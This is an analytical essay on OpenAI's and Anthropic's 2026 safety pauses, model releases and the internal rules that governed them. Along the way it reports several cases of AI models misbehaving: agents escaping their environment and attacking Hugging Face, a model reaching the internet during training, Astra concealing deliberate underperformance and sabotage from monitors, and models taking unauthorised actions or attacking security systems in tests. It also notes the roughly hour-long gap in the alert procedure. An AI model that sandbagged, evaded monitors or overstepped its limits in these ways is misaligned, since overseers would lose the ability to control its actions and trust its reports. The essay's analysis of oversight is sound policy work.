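On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, have staff attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to more work.

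OpenAI gave different accounts of why it paused the training. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after that incident to harden its infrastructure. The framework arguably required some of the pause if the finding on Astra was the reason, but leaders chose the pause themselves if the reason was the attack. Both probably contributed, since OpenAI's August announcement mentions both.

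OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The run was for future versions of Astra, and the company first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

The company had said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead, but had not said how much would be enough. Outsiders therefore could not use this condition to judge whether 28 August was the right day.

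### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The framework allowed this if the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and the company published some of its evidence that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other programs also check for abuse, so an attempt that gets past the model may still fail.

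OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack nearby security systems instead of completing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests after the Hugging Face attack, so the results are better evidence that it had fixed a known problem than that Astra would behave well in a new situation.

OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. This was a compromise between withholding the model and releasing everything it could do. The company expected its safety checks to interrupt some of ordinary customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

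OpenAI's least reassuring finding was that Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that monitors were less reliable at detecting bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming on a test and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI gave more weight to other tests, in which Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions.

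By the end of November, OpenAI had made monitorability central to its plans for the industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the criteria for passing the first common limit focus on monitorability. A rule that treated a decline in monitorability as a reason to stop might have made it difficult for OpenAI to justify releasing Astra in September.

### The pause after 20 September

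On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet because OpenAI had misconfigured its network. Automated monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member was investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI's new alert procedure required staff to pause only the activity that had triggered the alert, but leaders chose to stop much more. OpenAI later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". If it delayed a release by the same 11 days, OpenAI would have lost about $240 million in sales, based on the earlier estimate of $670 million for a month's delay. That estimate depends partly on a guess, but it suggests the decision was expensive.

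The episode also casts doubt on the decision to restart the large training run. On 28 August, OpenAI judged that its new security requirements were in place. A model got past the company's network controls 23 days later, although the public doesn't know whether that model came from the restarted run. In OpenAI's favour, it had added monitoring in case its other protections failed, and the monitoring worked.

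The company also ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence that the system works than the September alert, because the system's designers already knew what had happened in July.

### A model held back and its successor

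Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI rated this model as Critical, as it had the previous Astra, the framework required the company to withhold it until the problem was dealt with. In that case, the written rule and the leaders' judgement would have led to the same decision.

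About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that software developers and subscribers on several paid plans could use both from the first day. Both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

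OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as an efficient model for everyday work, and developers pay a quarter as much for it as for GPT-6.2 Astra. So 11 weeks after designating its first Critical model, OpenAI was selling an everyday model with the same rating. This is reasonable if the safeguards are as good as the company believes, but it also means that a Critical rating, which had been a reason to halt development, had become normal for a new release.

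### Anthropic's summer pause

When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Given its length, the pause had probably begun before Anthropic commented on OpenAI. If so, for part of August it appeared to the public that only one of the two companies had stopped any training.

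Anthropic's policy did not require a pause, because in February the company had removed the link between dangerous capabilities and a halt. Both companies chose to pause reinforcement learning in particular because a model rewarded for completing a task may learn to complete it by breaking the rules. Both thought this had contributed to their incidents.

Anthropic also transferred about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It asked pretraining researchers to work on safeguards, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This condition was useful because it gave people who wanted to return to building products a reason to finish the security work. Its weakness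 is that Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when a team had met them.

Nolan reported that the transfers of engineers began in April, well before the incidents of late July. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model at the time. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. These decisions are better evidence of foresight than the training pause, which came after something had gone wrong.

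### Anthropic's decisions in November

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but delayed the start until January. Amodei announced the delay in an essay on 30 November and wrote that no security incident had prompted it. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The policy probably did not require this delay either. Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but at that threshold it had promised to delay mainly if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A week after Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI also released a model rated High for self-improvement.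 OpenAI defines its threshold differently, but its release would have made it hard for Anthropic to show a clear lead.

If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't judge how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were.

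Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as ensuring that safety and security keep up with development. The longer this pause lasts, the more it will cost Anthropic, because customers can buy newer models elsewhere, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which was released less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. But Anthropic's existing models remained on sale, so it kept most of its income.

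The 14-day waiting period is a much smaller sacrifice. If each new model helped to build the next, it would allow as many as 26 rounds of improvement in a year, compared with six under the 60-day wait that Amodei recommended. It would also allow a new generation every four weeks, which OpenAI treats as a marker of Critical self-improvement. Two weeks is less time than OpenAI took to decide whether Astra was Critical. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and said Anthropic might extend the waiting period.

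The November decisions are some of the best evidence that leaders will slow down without an incident to force them. But Anthropic was also under outside pressure. METR had published its doubts about the company's risk assessment on 5 November, and Anthropic had become a public company on 19 November.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if the company came to believe that nobody could develop it safely. thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would recognise this and act on it. This is a fair objection to leaving the decision to leaders, because such a promise depends on the judgement of people who have already decided they can manage the risks.

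### The rules OpenAI wrote afterwards

OpenAI's alert procedure is the closest of its new rules to an automatic trigger. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour in a bad case, even if everyone followed the procedure.

OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. Its training systems now have no live internet connection, and they stop a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A separate system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built Control Room into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it works even if researchers have not provided their own way to shut down an experiment.

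A fixed rule suits alerts well because they happen often, staff have little time to think, and pausing one job over a false alarm is much less disruptive than pausing a whole company.

OpenAI has been less definite about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices, and investigations of models that had misbehaved.

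But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It published these guidelines during its 11-day pause, when a strict requirement could have governed the restart. Instead, the company said it was still working on a framework to formalise the practices.

OpenAI now requires safety reviews before internal use and before release, in which it judges whether a model's protections are sufficient for the access it will have. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave. Once employees use a model, it may have access to the internet and the company's systems, so its behaviour matters more. Astra already had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

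These reviews correct one of the framework's main weaknesses, its emphasis on the moment of release. They could still become a formality if the people conducting them want the model to move on to the next stage.

OpenAI has also promised to revise the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the work was under way. The new version does not seem to have appeared by the beginning of December, 15 weeks later, although OpenAI had released three Critical models by then. Much of OpenAI's current practice is therefore described in blog posts, which the company can change more easily than a formal policy.

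### What employees, critics and rivals wanted

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* during the summer. It asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

Some people in the industry thought the letter had led to the summer pauses. One was Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wanted the companies to slow down "proactively" next time, before they lost control of a model. It is plausible from the timing that the letter had some influence, but both companies had also just had serious incidents.

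Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies to most of that summer's decisions. Rivals learned of OpenAI's two-week pause only when the company announced it, so they could not have planned to pause at the same time.

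In November, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Anthropic's pause over the summer shows how this uncertainty arises. Two labs can both hold back without knowing what the other is doing, and both may then resume work sooner than they would have if they had known.

### Would stricter rules have done better?

Leaders at both companies accepted pauses that no rule required. OpenAI stopped far more work in July and September than its written procedures demanded, and Anthropic slowed down in November without a new incident. These decisions are evidence that executives who are free to continue sometimes choose not to.

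But the pauses were short. Astra reached customers 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, and Anthropic's delay was due to last about six weeks. Similarly, in Barro and Gordon's model, a concern for reputation can make small sacrifices worthwhile but not very large ones. Nobody yet knows what these leaders would do if making a model safe took a year.

The same executives also decided when to resume. OpenAI's announcements of 18 August and 1 September mention no outside body that had to approve a restart. A reviewer with the power to refuse might have found the network flaw before the breach on 20 September, or might have missed it, as OpenAI's own testers apparently did.

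A rule that stopped all work on Astra as soon as OpenAI suspected it was Critical would have removed uncertainty about which work could continue, but could also have delayed the safeguards. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra.

A rule triggered by accidents would have worked better. OpenAI faced much the same decision in July and September, after models had escaped their test or training environments, and both times it stopped work widely. Kaplow's argument supports writing a detailed rule for a decision that recurs this often. OpenAI could commit to stopping similar work whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, and to restarting it only with outside consent. The requirement to stop would hardly have changed what its leaders did in 2026, but they would have needed outside consent to resume.

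The table lists the main decisions in order.

| Date and company | What leaders knew | What the written rule required | What they did | Cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, OpenAI | Agents had attacked Hugging Face | No pause | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Delays to research | Work resumed case by case |
| 7 August, OpenAI | Astra might be Critical | A halt at Critical, but unclear for a suspected case | Stopped work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Delays to parts of Astra | Much of it was still waiting on 18 August |
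| August, OpenAI | The attack and the finding on Astra | Unclear | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | Delays to new models | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| Summer, Anthropic | Its models had acted without permission in tests | No pause | Paused some training and moved staff to security | Several weeks of training, and new features | Teams returned after meeting security criteria |
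| 3 September, OpenAI | Astra was Critical and harder to monitor | Sufficient safeguards before release | Released it with restricted cyber access | Interruptions for legitimate users | OpenAI planned wider access for defenders |
| 20 September, OpenAI | A model had reached the internet | A pause of the affected activity | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A "real competitive cost" | Work resumed after 11 days |
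| Late September, OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits | Holding it back, if it was Critical | Shelved the release | An October launch | GPT-6.2 came out in November |
| 17 November, OpenAI | Both GPT-6.2 models were Critical | Sufficient safeguards before release | Released both with more monitoring | Not disclosed | Both went on sale |
| November, Anthropic | It had met its AI research threshold | A delay mainly if it had a clear lead | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
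| November, Anthropic | The same | No general halt to releases | Paused the general release of new frontier models | Sales of new models | Still in force on 30 November |
| 30 November, Anthropic | The same | No waiting period | Adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Two weeks for each model | Anthropic may lengthen it |
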